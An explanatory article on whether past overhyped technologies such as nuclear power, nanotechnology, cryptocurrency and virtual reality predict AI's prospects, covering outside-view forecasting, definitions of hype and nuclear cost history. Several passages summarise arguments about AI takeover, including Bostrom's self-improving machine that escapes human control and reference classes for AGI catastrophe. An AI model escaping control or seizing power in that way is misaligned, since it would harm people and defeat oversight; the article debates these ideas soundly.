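# Heavily hyped technologies that underdelivered as a reference class for AI

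## What is the argument from past hype, and who makes it?

The argument from past hype is that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably fall short of the large claims made about it, because most technologies once announced as world-changing by inventors, investors and journalists fell short of what their backers promised. Proponents cite nuclear power "too cheap to meter", molecular nanotechnology, cryptocurrency and virtual reality. People use the argument to doubt both commercial claims, such as that AI will remake most jobs and industries, and warnings, such as that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

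The blogger Terence Eden made the argument in a short post, *This time is different*, in February 2026. He lists twenty products and ideas, including 3D television, the wireless standard WiMAX, Beanie Babies, jetpacks, quantum computing and the failed video service Quibi. Eden complains that the people who promoted them now promote AI, and that they meet every doubt by insisting that this time is different. But he grants that everything on the list except Quibi survives in some form, and he expects AI to become one technology among many. A reader replied that the list leaves out the internet, which had its own bubble and then spread everywhere.

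Other writers use different examples. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, titled a March 2023 post *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble*. Jenson (2025), in *Hype is a Business Tool*, adds quadraphonic stereo and 3D printing, and recalls someone predicting that people would be printing iPhones within a few decades. He says the hype has run too far ahead of AI, but he does not think AI is doomed.

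Ethan Zuckerman, who writes on technology and society, makes the fullest case of this kind in Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026). His main example is the Segway, the self-balancing scooter. Before its launch in 2001, Steve Jobs said it would be as big a deal as the personal computer, and the investor John Doerr put in $38 million, at the time his firm's largest investment in any company. The machine worked as intended and found a market in city tours and airport policing. Zuckerman argues that such predictions are common because of investors' incentives. Doerr had a financial stake in the Segway, and venture capital funds expect most of their investments to fail and a few to make up for the losses, so people lose little by making a wrong prediction. If people who promote AI have the same incentives, their enthusiasm is weak evidence that AI will deliver.

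### The argument in steps

Stated in full, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Prominent people herald AI as transformative, meaning that it will change how most people in a society live or work.
2. Most heralded technologies, those that prominent people publicly predicted would change society on a large scale, did not transform it.
3. So AI probably will not transform society either.

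Forecasters call the heralded technologies a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to a new case to help predict it. The base rate is the share of those technologies that transformed society. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called taking the outside view, as opposed to the inside view, which relies on the details of the case at hand.

The standard illustration is a team in Israel that set out in 1976 to write a high-school course on judgement and decision making. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993), a paper on how people judge risk, describes the case, and the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the passage. After a year's work, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked every member to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on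 curriculum development to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish, and that this team's resources and potential seemed slightly below average. The team ignored the forecast and finished some eight years later.

The slips of paper gave the inside view, and the expert's recollection gave the outside view, with the earlier teams as the reference class and 40% as the base rate of giving up. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people plan too optimistically because they treat the problem in front of them as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that in 2005 the American Planning Association recommended reference class forecasting, which takes the outside view, in addition to traditional methods.

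A base rate gives a forecaster a prior, the probability they start with before considering a piece of evidence. The probability after considering it is the posterior. Kahneman's team had a prior of 60% for finishing, or odds of 60 to 40. Suppose that the education ministry had already approved half the course, and that teams that finish are three times as likely to get that far as teams that give up. The odds triple, to 180 to 40, and the posterior is about 82%. For AI, suppose for illustration that one heralded technology in ten had transformed society. The odds that AI will do so would start at 1 to 9, and evidence nine times as likely for a transformative technology as for a disappointing one would make them even. A sceptic and an enthusiast can therefore disagree about the base rate, the strength of the evidence, or both.

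This shows two gaps in the short versions of the argument. First, Step 2 is a claim about "most" heralded technologies, which a list of failures cannot establish. Calculating a base rate from twenty disappointments also requires knowing how many heralded technologies succeeded, which is why the reader's remark about the internet matters. Second, Step 3 follows only if nothing known about AI sets it apart from the other members of the class. Kahneman asked his expert whether anything set the team apart, and the answer was no, but few people who list past fads ask the same question about AI.

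### Three different conclusions

People use the record of past hype to support at least three claims: that AI's economic effects will be modest, that advanced AI is far off, and that warnings of AI catastrophe deserve little weight. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other two.

The economic claim is closest to the argument as stated. Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, made it in 2024. Institutional Investor's *Goldman Sachs Throws Cold Water on AI Mania* quotes him naming virtual reality, the metaverse and blockchain as technologies that attracted substantial spending but found few real uses. At the time, he also criticised the performance of AI itself. According to 404 Media's *Goldman Sachs*, he said that even basic summarisation often produced illegible results.

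Two years later, Covello reviewed his forecast in Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a conversation published in June. He says that he was wrong about consumer adoption, which far exceeded his expectations, and that the technology has made "incredible progress". He remains at least as sceptical about the economics, because chipmakers are collecting the profits while the companies that buy the chips, and the businesses that deploy AI, have yet to show a return. This claim is about current profits and returns, so it doesn't depend on a comparison with virtual reality. It is also narrower than the claim that AI will have modest economic effects. Covello's colleague George Lee points out in the same conversation that competition may pass the gains from AI on to consumers, in which case investors could do badly even if the technology changed a great deal.

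A claim that advanced AI is far off is about timing, but the argument's three steps include no dates. A technology can miss its promised date and arrive later, or arrive on time and lose money. In Covello's two years, for example, rapid technical progress went together with poor returns. Arguing that advanced AI is decades away requires a record of dated predictions or evidence about current methods. Zuckerman cites an argument of the second kind, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's warning that companies like OpenAI are marching into a dead end. This is an inside-view argument, and past fads don't strengthen it.

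Doubting warnings about AI requires different evidence from doubting sales pitches. Warnings and sales pitches are different predictions, often from different people with different motives, and 3D television's poor sales have no bearing on how often warnings of disaster come true. Disappointing technologies can also do harm. Zuckerman complains that cryptocurrency failed to change society for the better and still ruined many of the people who invested in it.

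### An early version aimed at AI risk

In a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", the programmer Maciej Cegłowski used the outside view to argue against warnings of AI catastrophe. The text is on his website as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it in June 2026.

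Cegłowski argues against *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He summarizes its argument as saying that minds are physical things, human intelligence is not an upper limit, and computers work far faster than brains. A machine that reached human level could therefore redesign itself repeatedly, quickly far surpass people, and treat them as raw material for whatever goal it had.

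He first takes this on its merits, arguing that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to know that it can increase without limit. Intelligence also does not guarantee control over others, he says, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. The AI successes of the day came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and those networks had no obvious part that a program could keep improving to improve itself.

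He then argues from the outside view. He imagines people in robes coming to the door with an irrefutable argument that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone taking the inside view would weigh the argument, but someone taking the outside view would notice the robes, the remote compound and the visitors' habit of speaking in unison, and conclude that they are a cult however good the argument is. He thinks belief in superintelligence looks similar, and calls it "Religion 2.0", because it comes with a godlike being, several routes to immortality, a demand to act at once and a request for money.

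Cegłowski's reference class consists of apocalyptic beliefs, so it doesn't count against AI's prospects as a technology. He says near the start of the talk that machine intelligence will profoundly affect the world and change how the economy works. He accepts roughly what Eden doubts and rejects only the predicted catastrophe.

His opening story also fits poorly with his method. In 1945 American physicists asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. Cegłowski calls this a legitimate concern, and the physicists addressed it by calculation. Anyone who had treated it as just another prophecy of the end of the world would have dismissed it without examining it. He answers that the laws of nuclear reactions were well understood, whereas the study of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. That is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts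 of either doom or safety.

### Reference class tennis

The standard objection to such arguments is that a new case belongs to many reference classes, so each side can pick the one that suits it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has long warned of its dangers, named this "reference class tennis" in a 2010 LessWrong post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*.

Yudkowsky's example was a dispute over whether AI might one day improve itself at great speed. A contributor called taw classed that idea with beliefs in a coming new world, which taw said had a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with the rare jumps in the rate of growth. By his figures, the human population doubled about every 230,000 years in the age of hunting and every 860 years under farming, while the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. He extrapolated to a next phase in which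 the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of design by humans, which suggest that people who forecast continuity end up looking foolish. The three classes give incompatible forecasts, and nothing in any of them shows which to use.

Yudkowsky also examined the experiments behind the outside view's good reputation. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they correctly said one day before. Past experience predicts better than planning in such cases because the new task resembles many earlier ones. For this to work, Yudkowsky said, the new case must differ from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. He argued that self-improving AI differs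 more from farming and industry than they differ from each other, so comparing it to them is an analogy and doesn't justify ignoring other arguments.

Eden's list also does poorly on this test. Beanie Babies, small nuclear reactors and a video service have almost nothing in common except the way people promoted them. A class based on promotion can show how far to trust promoters, which is Zuckerman's point, but it is little help in judging what any particular technology can do.

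Hanson objected in the comments that he had argued about the details at length and had never tried to end the conversation. He regards the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. He thinks it matters most whether a forecaster's categories have a track record, and he thought Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving" needed one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, objected to the term "outside view" in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). He wrote that it originally meant reference class forecasting but had come to include extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. He argues that using the term this broadly gives the other methods credibility that experiments support only for reference classes. He wants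 people to drop the phrase and name the method they are using. One reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful distinction, and that asking speakers to be specific would be enough. Kokotajlo found that sensible but still preferred dropping the phrase.

He still favours reference classes, but he disputes the claim that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has yet seen advanced AI take off. He thinks this is backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases to count. In his terms, Eden's list is an analogy, which may rest on few cases and loose similarities, and Cegłowski's robed visitors are an appeal to weirdness. Both kinds of argument can be reasonable, but the homework studies aren't evidence for either.

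In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff gathers reference classes for the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with abilities beyond human level. He defends the method against both complaints. He answers the charge that it halts conversation by saying that a reference class should start the discussion. He cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's finding in *Superforecasting* that the best forecasters typically begin from a base rate and then adjust, and he recommends adjusting through odds, as in the calculation for Kahneman's team.

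He finds the objection about reference class tennis informative but not very damaging. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of their results shows what range is reasonable, and comparing them shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, a forecaster who starts from what humans did to other animal species will worry about AI more than one who starts from known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids. He lists reasons for and against each class and gives less weight to the classes he trusts less. He admits that this takes judgement, but a critic can see each judgement and dispute it.

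One of his reference classes is previous inventions, and he says superhuman AI perhaps most obviously belongs there. He also points out the weakness of that class, which is that deciding which inventions looked major or threatening beforehand, and which turned out to be transformative, is subjective. Two people using different definitions could get different base rates from the same history.

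## What counts as hype, and what counts as falling short?

To calculate how often hyped technologies fail, a forecaster needs one rule for which technologies were hyped and another for which failed. Writers on the subject disagree about both, and some use definitions that predetermine the failure rate.

### Definitions of hype

*Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found that "AI hype" has no commonly shared meaning. The report drew on a literature review and interviews with colleagues and experts. Some people used the term for start-ups whose valuations had outpaced their profits. Others used it for organisations that label work as AI when it has little to do with AI, or for predictions about when AI would gain certain abilities.

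Some definitions of hype concern evidence. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, defines AI hype as any performance claim, story about capabilities or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) gives Placani's definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". A reader can apply these definitions before it is clear how the technology will turn out, but doing so still requires judgement. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”*, argues that hype is exaggeration of the positive side of science that undermines the goals of science communication in a given context, so calling something hype involves a value judgement.

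*Notes on Hype* (Powers, 2012), which draws its examples mainly from popular music, defines hype as anticipation that builds as promotion circulates, "resulting in a crisis of value" when the thing cannot deliver. For example, critics praised the band Black Kids in 2007 on the strength of four recorded songs and an unpolished live show, until a music blog declared that the hype must be stopped. The definition suits the study of publicity, but it can't be used to find a base rate, because it makes the failure rate of hyped technologies 100% by definition. The same problem arises when people call a technology "hype" only after it has let them down.

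Sociologists of expectations approach hype differently, by studying how predictions affect the people who hear them. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, describe this work as a study of the "performative force" of expectations, meaning that a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, review how shared expectations motivate companies, funders and researchers and give them a common reference point, so that they work towards the same thing. They also quote Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), who call expectations "wishful enactments of a desired future" in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

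If the sociologists are right, hype contributes to success by bringing in money and engineers that a technology would otherwise lack. That weakens any argument that treats hype as a sign of failure, but it does not make the promises reliable. The Expectations Network, whose members have studied such promises since 2002, writes on its *About the network* page that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to the eventual outcome.

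Pollock and Williams (2026), in *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, report that most scholars think people can tell hype from a technology's real merits only in hindsight. Pollock and Williams disagree, arguing that industry analysts cannot verify promises but can judge which are more plausible. This matters for forecasting because, if people can identify hype only in hindsight, nobody can know whether AI belongs in the reference class until its outcome is known, which is too late for a forecast to be useful.

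A definition of hype is most useful for counting if it leaves the outcome open. Hype here means public expectation of a technology that exceeds what the evidence supports, though the expectation can still turn out to be right. Underdelivery means failing to meet a stated promise by a stated date, and a technology can underdeliver and still be useful. "Heralded" is easier to apply than "hyped", because old speeches and newspapers show who predicted what, whereas deciding how far a prediction exceeded the evidence takes more judgement.

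### Five choices

Even with these definitions, the class of heralded technologies that fell short has no members until someone answers five questions:

1. Who must have done the heralding?
2. What did they promise?
3. By what date?
4. What yardstick measures the result?
5. Is the unit a technology, or a single claim about it?

The size of the reference class depends on who must promote a technology for it to count as hyped. Powers quotes a blogger who wrote in 2011 that Google's purchase of Motorola Mobility would "spawn something of epic proportions". In January 2000 President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme. If a blogger's enthusiasm is enough, the class will contain thousands of short-lived products, nearly all of which will have failed, but if a head of government must be involved, it will be tiny.

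Whether a technology fell short depends just as much on which promise is judged. According to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, an essay by a writer with a degree in the subject, Clinton spoke of devices that would translate foreign languages at the speed of speech, and of molecular computers the size of a teardrop. Phones now translate speech, but nobody sells the teardrop-sized computers. K. Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described machines that could copy themselves and build objects atom by atom, and these do not exist. In 2002 the US standards agency, NIST, projected a nanotechnology market of more than $1 trillion by 2015. That projection could be counted as met or missed, depending on whether the market includes the full price of a phone when only some of its parts are nanoscale. Selin (2006) points out that people also associated nanotechnology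 with threats, including the "grey goo" that runaway machines might leave behind.

Promises also change after the fact. Shi and Herniman trace how cryptocurrency was presented as a "peer to peer electronic cash system" in 2008, and later as a replacement for state money, a means of frictionless commerce and a path to true democracy. Caulfield describes a genetic revolution that was first about gene therapy, then about genes that predict disease, and then about personalised medicine. Brown and Michael (2003) observe in *A Sociology of Expectations* that people commonly redefine earlier expectations to fit how things turned out. A fair score therefore has to be based on what boosters said at the time.

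In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) uses the term "deep hype" for promises of a transformed civilisation in an undefined future, and applies it to AGI. He argues that such promises can hold investors' attention for longer than ordinary hype because they are almost impossible to check in the present. This limits sceptics as well as boosters, since a promise that cannot be checked cannot be counted as broken.

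The Centre for Future Generations lists several very different senses in which writers call AI "transformative". The weakest covers the reorganisation of industries that AI has already caused. The strongest requires a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Hardly any invention in history would qualify in that sense, and the internet probably would not. In between are "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and AI doing most full-time jobs or earning more than half of all wages. A forecaster who judges past technologies by the strongest sense and AI by the weakest, or the reverse, cannot meaningfully compare them. The sense used so far, a change in how most people in a society live or work, lies between the extremes.

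The track record depends on whether we count technologies or claims. Suppose boosters made ten dated predictions about the internet and seven failed. The internet would be one success in a count of technologies, but a count of claims would include seven failures and three successes. Counting claims will usually make the record look worse, because successful technologies attract foolish predictions too. Claims are the right unit for deciding whether to believe a particular executive's forecast about AI, but technologies are the better unit for deciding whether AI will transform society.

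### Four outcomes, and success under another name

"Failed" can cover several different results. Some technologies vanish, as Quibi did, some settle into a niche, as the Segway did, and a few become transformative. Others become widely useful but fall short of the promise. Nuclear power, for example, supplies about 9% of the world's electricity but never became too cheap to meter.

Quibi is the only technology on Eden's list that vanished, though lists of past fads suggest that many do. According to *How to spot hype in a scientific field*, Science Media Centre Spain's guide for journalists, fields that look revolutionary but fade after years of promise more often than not lead to modest advances in the long term. An investor who paid for a revolution may call a modest advance a failure, even though a patient who benefits from it would not.

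Nanotechnology fits none of the four outcomes neatly, because much of it succeeded under other names. The nanotechnology essay cites computer chips, quantum dots (crystals a few nanometres wide that improve the colours of television screens) and lipid nanoparticles (fatty particles that carry RNA into cells in Covid-19 vaccines). Makers seldom use the word "nanotechnology" to sell these products, so public interest in the word fell while the products spread.

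The claim is strongest for the vaccines and screens, which grew out of research on nanoscale materials. It is weaker for chips, because chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades before Clinton's speech and would have continued without it. Counting chips as a success for nanotechnology looks like the redefinition that Brown and Michael describe. But a sceptic who excludes the vaccines because nobody calls them nanotechnology makes the opposite mistake, by going by the name instead of the technology.

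### Scoring five technologies

The effect of these choices is easiest to see by scoring the sceptics' four usual examples and the internet. Each needs a promise from the time:

- For nuclear power, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, spoke in 1954 of electricity too cheap to meter.
- For nanotechnology, the promise is Drexler's atom-by-atom manufacturing.
- For cryptocurrency, it is electronic cash that people would use in place of banks.
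- For virtual reality, it is Mark Zuckerberg's statement on buying the headset maker Oculus in 2014 that such technology would one day be part of daily life for billions of people.
- For the internet, it is the "information superhighway", Al Gore's phrase for a network that would reach ordinary homes.

The table scores them as of 2026, taking "most people" to mean most people in the world.

| Technology | Met the boosters' promise? | Used by most people? | Changed how most people live? |
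|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | No | Yes, as part of the electricity supply | No |
| Nanotechnology | No | Yes, inside other products | No, unless chips count |
| Cryptocurrency | No | No | No |
| Virtual reality | Not so far | No | No |
| Internet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Share that failed** | **4 of 5** | **2 of 5** | **4 of 5, or 3 of 5 with chips** |

The failure rate for the same five technologies is therefore 80% or 40%, depending on the column. Several of the scores could also change. Nuclear power passes the usage test because most people live in countries where nuclear plants supply some of the electricity. If the test required nuclear plants to supply most of a person's electricity, and required people to buy nanotechnology under its own name, four of the five would fail. Zuckerberg gave no date for his virtual reality promise, so it has not strictly been broken. Leaving virtual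 reality out makes the first column three failures in four. If someone had scored the internet at the end of 2001 against the promises of online shops that had just gone bankrupt, all five would have failed.

Small changes of this kind affect forecasts about AI. The previous section's illustrative evidence is nine times as likely for a transformative technology as for a disappointing one. If the test is whether a technology changed how most people live, and one technology in five passed, the odds for AI start at 1 to 4 and that evidence raises them to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If chips count as nanotechnology, two in five passed, so the odds start at 2 to 3 and rise to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Five hand-picked cases can't provide a reliable base rate anyway, since four of them are on the list because sceptics find them useful.

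The usage column alone is weak evidence of whether a technology fell short, because billions of people can use a product without living differently. French households get about two-thirds of their electricity from nuclear plants, but they live much like households in neighbouring countries.

### Amara's law and the year of scoring

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, is credited with the remark that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If this remark, known as Amara's law, is right, anyone who judges a technology early will tend to record a disappointment, and some of those judgments will later look mistaken.

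The internet is the usual example of a technology that could have been judged a failure too early. In 2001, just after the dot-com crash, fewer than one person in ten worldwide used it. By the mid-2020s about seven in ten did. Powers reports that in 2011 the consultancy Gartner saw a deserved backlash against cloud computing and expected internet television and tablets to be overhyped next. Someone scoring technologies in 2012 might well have counted cloud computing as a failure, but businesses now run much of their software in the cloud, and watching television over the internet is ordinary.

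But a technology's record does not always improve with time. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17% in the mid-1990s and has since fallen by almost half. The Segway has had a quarter of a century, and its effect has still not exceeded early expectations. Amara's law describes technologies that eventually succeed, but it gives no way to identify them in advance. It also doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, so a booster can always answer a disappointment by asking for more time.

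One remedy is to score every technology at the same age, since the table gives the internet about fifteen more years than cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency is 18 years old in 2026, counting from Bitcoin's founding paper in 2008. Gore's phrase "information superhighway" was widely used by 1993, and 18 years later only about a third of the world's people were online. The internet would therefore also have failed the worldwide test at that age, although most Americans already used it. Even so, far fewer people own cryptocurrency today than used the internet in 2011.

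Whatever age is chosen for scoring technologies, some will not have reached it yet. These have to be counted separately, as undecided. Counting them as failures would raise the failure rate simply because they are new, and counting them as successes would mean accepting their promoters' claims untested.

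## Why did nuclear power and molecular nanotechnology fall short of their promises?

Nuclear power and molecular nanotechnology both appear on sceptics' lists of overhyped technologies, but they fell short in different ways. Although nuclear reactors worked, many plants cost far more than their builders expected. Nobody has built the atom-placing machines at the centre of molecular nanotechnology.

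### What Strauss predicted

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity too cheap to meter. He also forecast an end to great famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives. He added that a serious government body should not make predictions, and that these were his own.

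"Too cheap to meter" means cheap enough to sell for a flat fee, rather than free. If an extra unit of electricity costs almost nothing to supply, a company can save itself the trouble of measuring how much each customer uses. In a radio interview a few days later, Strauss compared the electricity he expected with water, which he said was already too cheap to be metered. He said he hoped to live to see this, but it had not happened when he died in 1974, and American homes still have electricity meters.

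Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that Strauss was talking about fusion, not fission, which powers every commercial reactor. He named no power source in the famous passage, and he championed the AEC's fusion programme, which was still secret. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, made this case in 1980, citing Strauss's son and a biographer.

Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reviews the dispute in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and concludes that Strauss probably meant fission. Strauss's papers contain no sign that he meant fusion, and the rest of the speech dealt with fission. The radio interviewers asked him about "commercial power from atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the forecast. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

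Few people in the power industry shared his optimism. Months before the speech, the AEC had told Congress that the cost of reactors could fall to about that of conventional plants. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, a utility, called "too cheap to meter" a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a delusion. James Ramey, who later became an AEC commissioner, said that nobody had taken the statement very seriously. The phrase spread partly through William Laurence, a *New York Times* science reporter, who predicted that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power could compete.

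Reactor manufacturers were also optimistic, though more modestly. In the early and mid-1960s they sold about a dozen plants in the United States at fixed prices, and by one estimate lost more than $1 billion on them. They then stopped offering fixed prices and passed the risk of cost overruns to their customers.

A sceptic who judges nuclear power by Strauss's phrase is using a promise that the industry itself rejected. The AEC's forecast of rough cost parity with conventional plants is a fairer test, and by that test the result varies by country because construction costs varied.

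### What reactors cost to build

Construction accounts for 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), by the US think tank IFP. For a gas plant, fuel can account for up to 70%. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap, as Laurence expected, but that saves little when most of the cost is construction.

Researchers usually compare plants by their "overnight cost", which leaves out interest on money borrowed during construction, as if the plant were built in one night. The table gives overnight costs per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars, except for France and China, where it gives the change over time. The dates are when construction began unless marked otherwise.

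| Country | How overnight costs changed | Main doubt about the figures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | From about $1,000 in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after 1979 | Costs varied widely, and one late plant in Florida cost only $3,100 |
| France | Up about 1.5-fold on the state auditor's figures, or 3.5-fold on an earlier estimate | Critics say the auditor left out some costs |
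| Japan | From $1,300–2,400 for most 1970s plants to $2,200–5,700 from the 1980s to 2004 | Few independently checked data |
| South Korea | From $3,500 in 1972 to $1,690 in 1997, then $1,762–2,061 from 2008 to 2013 | The utility supplied the data, with no independent audit |
| China | Halved by the early 2000s and roughly stable since | Few independently checked data |

Most of the dollar figures come from a dataset that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016, as reported in Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a 2026 essay on US energy policy. The French figures come from *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2015), and the Chinese figures from *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025).

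The American record is the worst, and it contradicts engineers' usual assumption that a technology gets cheaper with practice. They measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. Industry guidelines for new reactor designs assume a learning rate of about 6%, so three doublings would cut the cost by 17%. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, calculated the actual rate from 107 American plants and got minus 115%. Each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost by about 2.15, so three doublings would raise it about tenfold.

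Koomey and Hultman (2007), in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, studied the busbar cost, which is the cost of electricity before delivery, at 99 American reactors. They argued that forecasts for new reactors need more justification when they differ greatly from the median historical cost. This is an argument for taking the outside view within a class of very similar projects.

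Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus thought the American and French records were misleading about construction costs. Their dataset covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of them worked, says that costs rose much more mildly in many countries than in the United States and fell in some. The three concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

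Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected this. They objected that overnight costs leave out interest, which is far higher for a plant that takes fifteen years to build than for one that takes five. They also objected to counting small demonstration reactors from the 1950s, whose falling costs reveal little about the large plants of later decades. They said the data for the modern era show costs falling only in South Korea.

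France shows how much the accounting matters. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's estimate of a 1.5-fold rise relies on figures that the state auditor, the Cour des Comptes, published in 2012. Koomey and colleagues say the auditor left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Adding those costs and the interest that the national utility, EDF, reported would raise the total for the French fleet from €73 billion to €106 billion.

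The critics are right about interest, because whoever pays for a reactor also pays the interest. But they also say in their reply that each country has its own cost trend, which makes it hard to blame the physics of reactors for the rise. Both sides accept that American costs rose steeply and that costs elsewhere followed different paths. The complaint that Lovering's team had not released its data no longer applies, because the Breakthrough Institute now offers it for download.

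Recent projects in the West have gone as badly as the old ones. The only two reactors begun and finished in the United States this century, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, cost about $35 billion and opened seven years late. That was double the estimate regulators relied on when they approved the project, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control and nuclear experts. In South Carolina, the builders of two more reactors of the same design gave up after spending $9 billion. In France, the single reactor Flamanville 3 cost €23 billion in total, according to Institut Avant-garde's *Relancer le nucléaire* (2025).

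### Why costs rose

Supporters of nuclear power often blame regulation. The number of US regulatory guides for reactors grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out finished work. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Using Lovering's data, Pielke reports that plants under construction at the time and finished later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. Overnight costs exclude interest, so longer borrowing cannot explain the increase.

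Some of the new rules were reasonable. IFP notes that early designers had ignored earthquakes until someone proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and that experts had thought a meltdown astonishingly unlikely. Regulation also can't explain the whole shortfall. Koomey and colleagues point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor, and attributed about 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 directly to safety staff and inspections on site. That building is only 3–4% of a plant's cost, so the share for whole plants may be different.

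Poor management was another cause. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the rise in plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, although the reactor model they studied stayed the same. Workers were unproductive for about three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because they were waiting for materials, tools or other crews. At the Vogtle and South Carolina sites, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume.

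Pielke blames American costs partly on a lack of standardisation. Four manufacturers sold dozens of designs to many separate utilities, so builders kept having to start over. South Korea chose one design in 1984 and had one state-owned company build it repeatedly. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque found that French costs fell as the number of similar reactors grew, although each new series was larger and cost more per unit of capacity.

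But repeating a design did not lower costs in the United States. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four of the standard American designs with the most capacity, and that in three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. One possible reason is that only the reactor was standard, while the rest of the plant, the site and the builder changed. South Korea's advantage may therefore have come from keeping the same company and suppliers as well as the same drawings.

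Competitors also got cheaper. Factories make solar panels and wind turbines in large numbers and improve with each batch, whereas crews build most of a reactor outdoors, on a site used only once. AI Impacts' *Nuclear power* quotes the investment bank Lazard's estimates of the full cost of electricity from new American plants, in 2010 dollars per megawatt-hour: $129–198 for nuclear, $44–73 for gas, $26–54 for onshore wind and $29–42 for large solar farms. This comparison understates the cost of relying on wind and solar, because it leaves out the cost of supplying power when the wind drops or the sun sets. According to a study cited by the MIT Climate Portal, nuclear power may be no more expensive than wind and solar in some regions once batteries are included, even at Vogtle's price.

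None of these causes is a failure of the reactor itself. Reactors run reliably for decades, and the countries that built them most cheaply used much the same physics as those that built them worst.

### Nuclear power and AI data centres

Nuclear plants generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). But their share of the world's electricity has shrunk since the 1990s because total supply grew faster. RenewEconomy, an Australian news site, reports that 404 reactors were operating at the start of 2026, down from a peak of 438 in 2002. Construction began on eleven reactors in 2025, nine in China and the other two in South Korea and Russia.

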